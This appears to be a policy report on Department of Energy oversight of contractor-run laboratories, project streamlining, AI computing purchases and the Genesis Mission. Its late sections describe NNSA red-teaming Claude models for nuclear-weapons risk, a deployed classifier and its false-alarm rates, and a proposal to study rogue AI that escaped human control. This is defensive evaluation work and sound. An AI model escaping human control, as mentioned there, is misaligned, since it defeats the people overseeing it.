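The two cases do not support a simple rule. In 1999 DOE had plenty of offices but nobody was responsible, while in 2012 it had deliberately stepped back and missed the kind of weakness that results do not reveal. More rules might not have helped in either case, since DOE already prohibited putting weapons codes on open networks and already expected its cameras to work. But laboratories usually get new rules after a failure. According to Physics Today, DOE's orders multiplied largely in response to safety and security lapses and the congressional attention they received.

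### The complaint about micromanagement

Laboratory contractors have long complained that DOE tells them how to do their work as well as what to do. In 1995 a commission led by Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, largely agreed. Its members visited the laboratories and concluded that detailed instructions from DOE and Congress were raising costs and damaging morale. They wanted a non-profit corporation with its own board to run the laboratories, free of most of DOE's rules. Neither Congress nor DOE adopted the plan.

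In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined NNSA for Congress. The panel compared it with better-run programmes, such as Navy nuclear propulsion, and concluded that the 1999 reform had failed. DOE and NNSA had overlapping staffs, the government and its contractors no longer trusted each other, and officials cared more about procedures than about finished work. The panel recommended putting NNSA back under the secretary's direct control, removing the duplicate staff and paying contractors fixed fees, but Congress left NNSA semi-autonomous.

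The fee proposal had some effect. In December 2016 NNSA awarded a new contract for Sandia with a larger guaranteed fee and a smaller performance fee.

The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories reviewed the whole laboratory system and reported in October 2015. It described a "transactional" relationship in which DOE graded contractors on detailed checklists instead of results. The Commission accepted that DOE needed its own rules for classified research and radioactive materials, but thought the contractors' own practices were enough for ordinary administration.

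William Madia, who oversaw SLAC for Stanford, told Physics Today that laboratory contracts had grown over three decades from as few as 30 pages to 600 or more. SLAC's contract had three clauses on buying American goods and two conflicting clauses on fees. Kimberly Budil of the University of California complained about a 93-page order on emergency management that specified how often to retrain staff and how many exercises to hold each year.

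After the commission reported, DOE tried a new contract with Stanford University for running SLAC. Over ten months, a joint team went through 223 DOE orders line by line and kept only those it thought the laboratory needed. Stanford's own rules replaced DOE's on purchasing, staffing and cybersecurity, and Stanford could approve contracts of up to $25 million. DOE kept its order on running accelerators, for which Stanford had no equivalent. At Fermilab, DOE relaxed about half a dozen orders without changing the contract, though neither side would give details.

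The National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration later checked what NNSA had done about the 2014 panel's advice. In their 2021 report, they described better relations between headquarters and the sites but continuing complaints about burdensome rules, and they urged NNSA to measure whether its reforms were working.

Much of the evidence in these reviews came from the people being supervised, and a page count does not show what a rule costs or prevents. Still, reviewers from industry, the armed forces and universities reached similar conclusions over 26 years, and the duplicate clauses at SLAC are hard to defend.

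### NNSA's own attempt

In January 2022 NNSA's administrator set up a team to find out what was slowing the agency down. The team conducted about 250 interviews, mostly with NNSA officials and contractors' representatives, and that September it produced a report, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative. GAO found that at least 12 of the report's 18 recommendations closely resembled those of earlier outside reviews.

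The team reported that repeated reviews took a lot of time but rarely changed a plan much. It also thought staff had become too afraid of risk, partly because about 40 percent of the laboratories' workers had less than five years' experience in the weapons complex. One of its recommendations was to give headquarters a deadline for each approval and treat silence as consent.

Some of the boldest proposals did not survive.

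| What the team proposed | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| Stop paying performance-based award fees | Kept them, because fixed fees would have been smaller and a weaker incentive |
| Reduce or remove controls on contractors' pay | Kept them, partly because officials would struggle to judge whether the costs were reasonable |
| Use SLAC's contract as a model | Decided that SLAC was too different from Livermore, and looked for smaller improvements |
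| Reduce approvals for low-risk subcontracts | Let contractors simply notify NNSA of some, but kept reviewing those of $100 million or more |
| Simplify rules for ordinary buildings | Allowed streamlined management of simple non-nuclear projects costing up to $100 million |

The people assigned to simplify Livermore's contract listed more than 200 "pain points". Most came from old policies and guidance written by the laboratory or by NNSA's field office there, not from the contract's requirements. If that is typical, Washington could cancel many of its orders and still leave much of the bureaucracy in place.

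By September 2024, NNSA counted 11 of its 15 reforms as implemented, which meant only that the people working on them had stopped taking significant action. For one reform, NNSA measured success by the time between its approval of a report to Congress and the report's release, which fell by more than 70 percent. It had few such measures for the riskier reforms.

### The 2025 memorandum

DOE headquarters had asked for ideas on efficiency, and all 17 laboratory directors replied in a joint letter. Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted several of their ideas for the contractor-run laboratories in a March 21 memorandum, *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright 2025).

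Wright raised the limit for delegating authority over construction and equipment projects from $50 million to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion that were going well, DOE would require independent reviews only at certain critical decisions, the formal approval points in a project. Projects above $1 billion would follow the old rules. Wright also ordered cuts to DOE's requirements on contractors' pay and a lighter approach to worker safety on subcontracted construction.

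John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory and chaired the directors' council, explained the $300 million figure to Zhang (2025) in *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs*. He said that "$50 million doesn't buy what it used to" and argued that extra approvals make sense for a complicated machine such as a neutron source but add little to a new office building.

Prices have risen, but not enough to justify a sixfold increase. Fifteen years of inflation at 4 percent would turn $50 million into only about $90 million. The argument about simple buildings is better. Fox News reported that laboratory leaders told Wright a building could cost them 60 percent more than it would cost a business across the street. Wright accepted that work with plutonium or dangerous technology may need costly extra rules, but saw no reason to apply them to ordinary commercial buildings. The 60 percent figure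 comes from people who wanted the rules changed, but even a much smaller difference would be worth investigating.

Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund DOE, called the aim of greater efficiency "laudable" in their letter to GAO, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) posted. But they feared that less oversight would cause more delays and overruns, and they asked GAO to investigate. They cited DOE tracking that showed 53 percent of its project portfolio, worth over $24 billion, missing its cost or schedule targets. That figure covers projects of every size, so it does not show that those below $300 million need more supervision.

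### What GAO found in July 2026

According to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, 80 projects were under way at the contractor-run laboratories and NNSA sites. Of these, 41 were expected to cost $300 million or less and 25 between $300 million and $1 billion, so the changes could affect 66 projects. The memorandum did not cover the 14 largest, which include NNSA's most expensive plants.

The Office of Science acted first. In April 2025 it let laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approve critical decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories. Most were ordinary improvements to buildings and utilities, but one was a $150 million computing project at Lawrence Berkeley. Together the 20 projects could cost about $2.8 billion, equal to roughly 4 percent of the total for all 80. Another Berkeley project on the list could cost as much as $386 million, well above the new limit.

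The office evidently did not trust every contractor equally. It kept control of eight other projects within the limit, and officials gave reasons such as staff shortages at a laboratory, poor performance, unclear scope, technical complexity and nuclear hazards. Fermilab was the only one of the office's ten laboratories with no project on the delegated list.

NNSA applied the memorandum to its production plants as well as its laboratories, but did not plan to let contractors approve critical decisions on any of its 13 projects within the limit. Its lawyers advised that those decisions were inherently governmental, meaning that only federal officials could make them. The Office of Science had already given contractor employees authority over the same kind of decision. GAO did not settle the legal question, so the two offices continue to follow opposite views of what a contractor may do.

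NNSA cut reviews. In September 2025, it got permission to combine some critical decisions. It can also hold only the independent reviews required by law before other critical decisions, although officials can still ask for more. The Office of Nuclear Energy delegated two projects at Idaho.

DOE officials told GAO that laboratory directors already reviewed and approved the same documents before sending them to federal officials. A second approval was therefore redundant, and dropping it would free people to work on troubled projects. NNSA officials added that poorly coordinated reviews can delay a project.

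GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer. It was especially concerned about peer reviews, in which outside specialists examine a project at least once a year. Eight laboratory projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion had been approved for construction, with completion scheduled from about five to almost 12 years after approval. Without annual reviews, a project could go a long time between outside examinations. Staff would also lose a chance to learn from other laboratories' mistakes.

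GAO could not say whether the changes had helped or done harm, because offices had only begun to make them and DOE was still deciding what its revised order would require. DOE had also not set specific goals or measures for success. The Office of Science had not estimated how much money or time delegation might save, and did not plan to. The office intended to rely on contractors' annual grades, which cover one laboratory at a time and cannot show whether the policy works across the department.

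DOE agreed to do better by September 30, 2027. It plans to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity, using data it already collects. That is a sensible start, but the Office of Science did not delegate some projects because they were in difficulty or unusually complex, so the delegated ones should do better even if delegation has no effect. Fifteen of the 20 delegated projects had already started construction, so DOE had approved their designs and budgets under the old system. Their results will be weak evidence of how well a laboratory director would judge a new proposal.

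### The August 2026 directives

DOE approved a new project order on August 5, 2026, less than three weeks after GAO's report, without waiting for that evidence. The table compares some of the new order's thresholds with those of the old order.

| Requirement | Old order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy secretary approves critical decisions | $750 million and above | $1 billion and above |
| Under secretary approves | $100 million to $750 million | $300 million to $1 billion |
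| Head of a programme office approves | $50 million to $100 million | $50 million to $300 million |
| DOE's central project office reviews the proposed baseline | $100 million and above | $300 million and above |
| Annual peer reviews | $100 million and above | About $300 million and above |
| Independent cost estimate before the baseline and before construction | $100 million and above | $100 million and above |

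Under the DOE order, officials may further delegate these approvals to the contractor for projects below $300 million. They may do the same for a larger project if it is fairly low-risk and the contractor has a good record. Standard commercial construction can qualify. The contractor must still give DOE a plan, performance targets and milestones.

The order is more permissive than Wright's memorandum on those larger projects, but it keeps the peer-review requirement for more projects. DOE and NNSA officials had read the memorandum as ending that requirement for all projects below $1 billion, while the order ends it only below about $300 million. The order also allows builders, in some cases, to pour concrete or put up steel before DOE formally approves the start of construction. That could save months on a simple building, but on a complicated plant it could repeat the mistake DOE made at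 Hanford.

One passage requires DOE to place authority and accountability for any project "firmly in the hands" of its federal project director. That requirement seems hard to reconcile with handing authority to the contractor. If a delegated project goes wrong, each side could reasonably blame the other.

The project order was one of about 58 directives that DOE revised or cancelled in the first phase of a wider initiative, formerly called Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab's contract contains 34 of them, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). More may follow. A Los Alamos official said in May that DOE was examining roughly 80 orders, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

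DOE argues in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that outdated and duplicative rules take scientists away from their work, and says it is acting on three decades of advice from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. It promises to keep rigorous standards for safety and security. DOE did receive that advice, but GAO has also criticised it over the same period for supervising its contractors too little.

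Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group near Livermore, objects in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that DOE is weakening protection for workers and neighbours while NNSA expands plutonium pit production. Outsiders have little chance to object before a change is made, because DOE can change its orders without a public comment period, as Michigan Public (2026) noted in a report on a separate reactor programme.

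When DOE cancels an order, the order stays in existing contracts until DOE amends each one. According to Fermilab's published list, DOE removed eight orders from the laboratory's contract on August 18, 2026, and added 26 new or revised ones. Some of the removals were probably consolidation, since DOE removed several older security orders on the same day it added a single order on safeguards and security. DOE had removed its general order on oversight from the contract in August 2025, a year after the laboratory's budget crisis.

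DOE also replaced its order on independent oversight. *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* uses that term only for checks by headquarters offices that do not manage the work. Inspectors from these offices must evaluate contractors' assurance systems, but under DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), they may not duplicate efforts subject to those systems. They must also avoid topics that others have assessed in the previous 12 months or plan to assess in the next 12. If an earlier assessment seems inadequate, they can examine the material concerns about it.

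This should spare laboratories from having several groups inspect the same electrical equipment. But a strict reading would be dangerous, because a contractor's assurance system is supposed to cover nearly everything that matters. At Hanford, for example, a DOE office rated such a system "effective" despite its poor record on serious issues, so an inspector who relied on that rating could have missed the problem.

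### Can DOE supervise too much and too little?

The department can supervise its contractors both too closely and too loosely, because the two complaints are mostly about different decisions. It can spend weeks approving a routine contract and still fail to notice that a uranium plant is billions of dollars over budget. In fiscal year 2022, NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff and 59,000 contractor staff, or roughly 33 contractor employees for each federal one. With so few federal staff, time spent on low-risk approvals leaves less time for checking cost estimates.

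The evidence of too little oversight is stronger than the evidence of micromanagement. Auditors have documented missing cost estimates, late warnings and unaudited subcontracts, while the evidence of micromanagement is largely interviews and examples. But overruns do not prove that more reviews would have helped. The Uranium Processing Facility overran its baseline even though NNSA had set that baseline under the full set of rules.

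A better test is whether a review can change a decision. The Office of Science's collider reviews met this test by leading the builders to raise their estimates, but NNSA's own team found other reviews that took time and changed little. Ending those would be an improvement, but ending reviews like the collider ones would probably cost more than it saved.

The new rules sort projects mainly by price, which is a crude way to tell these cases apart. Among the larger projects in GAO's 2008 review, the three with the worst overruns all had planned costs below $140 million, so under today's order DOE could have left them to the laboratory directors. Officials are supposed to consider complexity and risk before they delegate, and the Office of Science seems to have done so in 2025. It may also keep holding reviews that no rule requires, as it did for years. Risky projects are more likely to get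 too little supervision in a less careful office, or under a future secretary who wants faster results.

Delegation still requires capable federal staff, who must decide which contractors deserve more freedom, notice when a project is slipping and take the authority back. DOE has been losing those people. According to GAO, one office that managed large clean-energy projects went from 285 staff to about 40 in the first half of 2025. Requiring fewer reviews will make the shortage easier to manage, but it will also make it harder for the department to notice what it has overlooked.

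Unannounced tests are probably the best protection against another security failure like the one at Y-12. DOE's independent inspectors can still run them, including attempts to break into computer networks, and must give priority to classified information and other valuable assets. An AI company would learn more about the safety of its model from their findings than from a contractor's annual grade, provided that the ban on duplication does not stop the inspectors from testing what a contractor says it has already checked.

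## How fast the laboratories can move on AI

DOE relaxed its supervision partly so that the laboratories could work faster. Speed matters for AI because companies release new models every few months. A laboratory that needs four years to get a suitable computer, or one year to approve a piece of software, may end up studying models that people have stopped using.

Agility is how quickly an organisation turns a decision into a working capability and adapts when conditions change. The table splits it into five measures of time, each with a start and end point.

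| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Buying computing | The laboratory asks for proposals | The machine runs its users' work |
| Signing an agreement | One side makes an offer | Both sides sign |
| Clearing software for classified use | A team asks to install it | Staff can use it on a classified network |
| Hiring | A manager may fill a post | The new employee can do the work, with a clearance if the job needs one |
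| Redirecting money | The department changes its priorities | A laboratory can spend the funds |

There are reasonable dates for computers and for data centre agreements. For the other measures there is little more than testimony.

### Frontier, Lux and Discovery

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the first supercomputer to reach an exaflop, a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. The request for proposals went out in 2018, and Frontier first appeared in June 2022 in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

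Glenn Lockwood cited those dates in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, his 2024 response to a DOE request for advice on a proposed AI programme. Lockwood had left Berkeley Lab's supercomputing centre for Microsoft, so he knew both government and commercial computing, but his employer was in the AI business. He noted that DOE took four years to get from Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship, to Frontier, while Microsoft made a similar jump in less than two. Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took an exascale cluster from its first rack of equipment to its first job in under three weeks.

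The xAI comparison is unfair to DOE because the three weeks cover only installation, while Frontier's four years include writing the requirements, judging the bids and waiting for new chips. A comparable figure for xAI would include finding a building, securing electricity and ordering the hardware. The Microsoft comparison is better because it measures the time between one machine and the next for both organisations.

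Lockwood attributed the difference to priorities and did not say that DOE was incapable of moving faster. He asked what DOE had gained from the extra time. DOE could have set a 2020 deadline and accepted a smaller machine, which would have given scientists two more years of work. Or it could have started buying in 2020 and chosen chips that were closer to production.

In October 2025 DOE tried something close to that last idea. Its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) introduced Lux, which DOE would build with money from the chipmaker AMD, and Discovery, which it was buying in the traditional way. DOE said the new model would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months".

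| Machine | Method | Known start | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Traditional purchase | Request for proposals, 2018 | – | Entered the Top500 in June 2022 |
| Lux | Partnership with AMD | Announcement, October 27, 2025 | Early 2026 | Entered the Top500 on November 16, 2026 |
| Discovery | Traditional purchase | Announcement, October 27, 2025 | 2028 | Not yet delivered |

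Lux missed the department's date. In July 2026 it was still under construction, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported it live on November 20. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been more careful than the department. In *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*, it promised Lux only for "2026", a date it met.

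Just under 13 months from announcement to ranking is still quick for DOE. Frontier, whose contract DOE announced in May 2019, took about three years by the same measure. Neither figure includes the negotiations before the announcement.

Lux was also an easier purchase because it uses a chip that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on processors that were still in development when DOE announced it. Lux is much smaller than Frontier, too. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs both machines, gives Lux's Top500 speed as 221 petaflops (0.221 exaflops), which put it 14th. The ranking uses the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations need, so it understates Lux's speed for AI. At the lower precision that AI training can tolerate, Lux's peak speed is 20 exaflops.

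DOE's programmes get only half of the machine. The other half is for paid use by outside partners and by AMD, for its own development and testing. The half set aside for the Genesis Mission is equivalent to about 1,600 AI chips running all year, while the largest private clusters have hundreds of thousands. Sharing a machine with its supplier makes sense for getting some capacity quickly, but it would be a poor way to get a large amount.

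The traditional route does not seem to be getting faster. Oak Ridge's last three flagship machines arrived in 2012, 2018 (Summit) and 2022 (Frontier). If Discovery arrives on time in 2028, it will come six years after Frontier, compared with four years between Summit and Frontier.

### Private data centres on DOE land

When a company pays for its own computers, DOE only has to lease it land. In July 2025 DOE picked four of its 16 candidate sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River. By early October it had asked for proposals for all of them except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

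| Site | Progress by the latest known date |
|---|---|
| Paducah | DOE asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its partners on July 29, 2026. It was still working on the lease in late August. |
| Savannah River | NNSA chose the engineering firm Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease. |
| Oak Ridge | Companies had until December 1, 2025 to send proposals. By late August 2026 DOE was turning them down. |
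| Idaho | DOE planned to choose by December 19, 2025, but does not appear to have announced a choice. |

Paducah is the furthest along. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run a data centre campus, and the power company NextEra would build gas plants and batteries to supply it. The campus would need 1.8 gigawatts, about 60 times what El Capitan draws. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, nearly six years after it named the site, and Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement.

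Amentum, also a partner in the Fermilab contract, would build a 1-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply at Savannah River. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) quotes NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, as saying that working with the private sector means "we can move faster". NNSA had taken about ten months after requesting proposals to select a company for negotiations.

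DOE took almost nine months to turn down the companies that bid at Oak Ridge. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE wanted to focus on finishing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, an Ohio site that was not among the original four. A DOE spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. The Office of Environmental Management was handling the Oak Ridge proposals, and its staff shortage may have limited it to two sites at once, though DOE has not said so.

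Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gave the December date for Idaho. DOE had allowed about three months for the choice there, which looks optimistic compared with the eight months at Paducah and ten at Savannah River.

Some of this delay is outside DOE's control. Gigawatts of new generation take years to build anywhere, and a company on private land would also need permits and a grid connection. But the department does control choosing a partner and agreeing on a lease, and after a year it had partners at two of the four sites. Federal offices ran the selections, so the delays are weak evidence about the laboratories themselves.

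### What Lockwood got right

Lockwood wrote in response to plans for FASST, an AI programme for which DOE hoped to get an initial $12 billion. He mainly argued that DOE used to set the direction of high-performance computing and would now have to follow. Four customers had accounted for almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, each buying more than DOE's science and weapons programmes could afford. He thought DOE had too little buying power to sustain a competitive market for AI chips by itself.

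Events have supported him. In November 2026 the Top500 list had the fewest new systems in its 33 years, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the drop to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. DOE also no longer has the three fastest machines on the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked a Chinese system, LineShine, first in June, with El Capitan second and Frontier third, and LineShine still led in November.

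Lockwood also advised DOE not to train very large models. Meta had needed 54 days on a cluster of roughly Frontier's size to train Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time. He estimated that the same training would take Frontier at least three to six months, during which it could not be used for other science. He suggested that DOE instead use companies' models to generate training data, and combine that with its own scientific data to build small specialised models. The advice still holds, because although Lux has better chips for training large models, companies' training runs have become much larger.

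Lockwood was less convincing about partnerships. He argued that suppliers such as AMD and IBM exist to help other organisations, while AI companies want to change the world directly and have little need of DOE. They did not lack money, so DOE would need to offer them something else. Lux does not test this claim, since AMD is one of the suppliers he expected to cooperate. But OpenAI has since put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, and CSIS found that AI developers want the laboratories' data, so DOE seems to have had more to offer than he thought.

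He wrote that DOE should accept more risk in procurement and skip some of the long reviews that come before a big purchase, even though it would get less computing for each dollar. That is reasonable for a cluster of standard chips, though it would be bad advice for a plutonium building. The chips will be out of date in a few years, so a year's delay wastes much of their value. DOE has moved some way towards his approach by delegating approvals for a computing project at Berkeley.

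In later notes, Lockwood blamed a lack of pressure. If Frontier is six to twelve months late, some researchers wait longer to run a larger simulation, while a company facing the same delay could lose a lot of money. Lux was delayed by roughly six to twelve months.

### The view from Los Alamos

A year after Lockwood's critique, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all at Los Alamos, made a similar complaint from inside the weapons programme. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argued that defence planning depends on the United States developing weapons and defences as fast as science gives its adversaries new options. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, while AI can bring scientific results forward by generations. They calculated that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, computers would not have predicted protein structures as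 accurately as the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

The paper says there is "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defence needs. It attributes this mainly to a lack of computing and the lack of an agile process for policy and procurement. It gives no dates or examples, so a reader cannot tell how long it takes to clear a model for a classified network.

Review delays matter more for AI than for most software. Before anyone can run a program on a classified network, an official has to accept the security risk, and a new version may need another review. Weapons simulation codes change slowly enough for the delay to be tolerable, but a better AI model may come out before the review of the current one is over. Lux does not solve the problem, because it has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled data but not classified work.

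Generous and his colleagues want an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would look for new military technologies and for weaknesses in existing ones. Their case rests on cost. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and perhaps a million dollars to find one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worthless, but if checking them is cheap, one success is enough. If this is right, how quickly the laboratories can buy computing may matter more than how quickly they can hire.

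They also propose a new organisation inside the laboratories, shielded from the structures, habits and policies that tie staff to old ways of working but "tightly integrated with mission needs". It would try out new methods quickly and then spread them to everyone else.

The authors have an interest in the answer, since their own laboratory would be an obvious home for both. But they put some of the blame on the laboratories, which makes their diagnosis more credible. The diagnosis also fits what NNSA found at Livermore, where most of the obstacles originated locally. A contractor could immediately exempt a new unit from the contractor's own purchasing rules, but not from federal secrecy rules, and it could not give the unit money that Congress had meant for something else.

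An insulated unit could also weaken security. The paper recommends studying rogue AI, meaning systems that have escaped human control, on a computer cut off from outside networks. If the insulated unit did this work, the laboratory's most dangerous software would sit in the part with the fewest rules. Los Alamos took years to notice Wen Ho Lee's copying. An insulated unit could reasonably have looser rules on purchasing and staffing, but its security rules should be at least as strict as those for the rest of the laboratory.

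### Hiring and keeping staff

The contractor model helps most with hiring, because a laboratory can choose a candidate and agree on a salary outside civil service rules. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 covered DOE's own staff but not the contractors' employees. If DOE had to build an AI testing team within a few months, it would do better to ask a laboratory than to recruit the team at headquarters.

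The contractor's freedom has limits. DOE still has some control over pay, though Wright has ordered it to loosen its requirements. The government must also clear anyone who will work with nuclear weapons information. A laboratory can therefore hire a machine learning engineer quickly but still have to wait before the engineer can start on the most sensitive tests.

Laboratories must also compete with AI companies for researchers, and there are few public figures on how badly they are losing. An example in the Los Alamos paper assumes that an expert mathematician earns $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year. That figure is illustrative, not an actual laboratory salary, but leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much once shares are included. No contractor can match that with public money, however flexible its pay rules.

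Lockwood is one of the people the laboratories lost. In his notes he recommends that laboratories plan for constant turnover, as they already do with postdoctoral researchers, and expect people to "graduate from government to industry". He also recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments, so that staff can work in industry without leaving for good. He doubts that an easier working life will keep many people, because the most driven people work too hard wherever they are. These are one former employee's opinions. A count of how many AI specialists each laboratory hires and loses in a year would be better evidence, and the laboratories could easily collect it.

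Turnover would do more damage to a DOE project to train large models than to one that tests whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Training would need the same engineers that AI companies want most. Testing needs some of those engineers, but it also needs weapons scientists, whose knowledge few other employers can use.

### Redirecting money

DOE can fairly easily change what a laboratory works on. Paying for the new work is harder, because Congress funds particular programmes and the department cannot freely move money between them.

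The Genesis Mission is the best recent test of how fast the laboratories can move on AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) dates the launch to July 2026, eight months after the mission was created. That is fast for a department that spent four years acquiring Frontier, but announcing $5 billion does not mean the laboratories have received it.

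Starting a programme quickly is of limited use if the funding does not last. Lockwood complains that government budgets swing by as much as 8 percent, which drives away partners and staff. His figure comes from the National Science Foundation, not DOE, but high energy physics research at DOE's laboratories took a larger cut in 2026. An AI researcher choosing between a laboratory and a company would have good reason to ask how long the Genesis funding will last.

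## AI testing and the Genesis Mission

DOE's own AI work is more direct evidence of its capacity to govern AI than the cost of a plutonium plant. NNSA has examined a company's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and DOE has led the Genesis Mission since November 2025. The testing is closer to the role proposed for DOE as an evaluator of frontier AI, but most of it is secret. The Genesis Mission is easier to follow, but it aims to use AI in science, so it is weaker evidence of how well DOE can judge someone else's model.

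### Testing models for nuclear risks

The best-documented testing is of Anthropic's models. In August 2025 the company announced that NNSA had been assessing its Claude models since April 2024 to see whether they could help spread nuclear weapons. Government specialists questioned the models, a practice called red teaming, in a secure environment. Anthropic does not publish the findings. A list of the dangerous questions that a model answered correctly would be useful to a bomb-maker.

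After about a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a set of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the secrecy level of the indicators low enough for the company's engineers to use them. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts. The classifier was right about 96 percent of the time, missing roughly one in twenty dangerous prompts and raising no false alarms. The company began running it on real conversations with Claude.

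The test results are less reassuring than they look, because nearly everyone who asks about uranium has an innocent reason. A test of a few hundred prompts cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Once the classifier was in use, Anthropic found that it flagged some harmless conversations, particularly when nuclear matters were in the news.

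Still, the classifier is probably the best evidence in DOE's favour on any AI task. NNSA turned secret knowledge into something a private company could use, and the company deployed it. The work took a year, which is slow by AI companies' standards, though adapting the indicators for another company should be quicker. But the classifier does not show how well NNSA judged the models, and only people with clearances can check that.

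Under a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024, NNSA was to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). DOE was also to supply expertise and facilities for other tests and help coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats. The announcement lists instructions but no results. The memorandum did not require companies to hand over their models.

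Biden left office three months later, but the testing seems to have continued. DOE's 2025 AI strategy described assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models, and Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA's evaluations were continuing.

The laboratories also joined a wider effort, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, chaired by the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten laboratories as founding members, including all three NNSA laboratories. The Defense and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health also joined. Members were to develop new tests and jointly assess risks in areas from nuclear weapons to cyberattacks. The announcement gave no dates for this work and included no commitment to publish the results.

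The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. It is hard to tell from outside how active the task force still is. Under its design, NNSA leads on nuclear questions, but on most others the laboratories contribute to work that a different department runs. This shows that DOE was never meant to be the government's general AI tester.

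### The Genesis order and its deadlines

*Executive Order 14363*, which President Trump signed on November 24, 2025, compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and directed the energy secretary to create an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would join the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic equipment, so that AI could help design and run experiments.

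DOE says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Scientists have no agreed way to measure either, so it would be hard to disprove a claim by DOE that it had succeeded or by critics that it had failed. The deadlines in the Genesis Mission order are more specific.

| Deadline | What the order required | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | DOE named 26 challenges, and later 33 |
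| February 22, 2026 | Identify computing resources for the mission | An internal task, with no duty to publish |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | An internal task, with no duty to publish |
| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | An internal task, with no duty to publish |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on July 22 |
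| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on progress | DOE published a fact sheet that day |

DOE could have met or missed most of these dates without anyone outside the government knowing. The August deadline is the most useful for judging DOE, because it is easier to tell whether a platform works. But the order required the secretary only to "seek to" demonstrate the platform, if money allowed.

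DOE showed the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video that started after several delays and false starts and disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed a gateway where a researcher can choose among companies' AI models and start work with "no waiting on procurement". A single login would give people at any partner institution access to the platform, which Oak Ridge's Gina Tourassi described as an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

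A common login is a sensible thing to build first when 17 laboratories have each had their own access rules. DOE's scattered structure makes this sort of shared service difficult. The video is poor proof that the platform works, and FedScoop's account does not connect it to any particular scientific challenge. Figures on how many researchers use the platform each week, and for what, would be better evidence. The order requires DOE to include user engagement in its yearly report to the president, but does not require it to publish that report.

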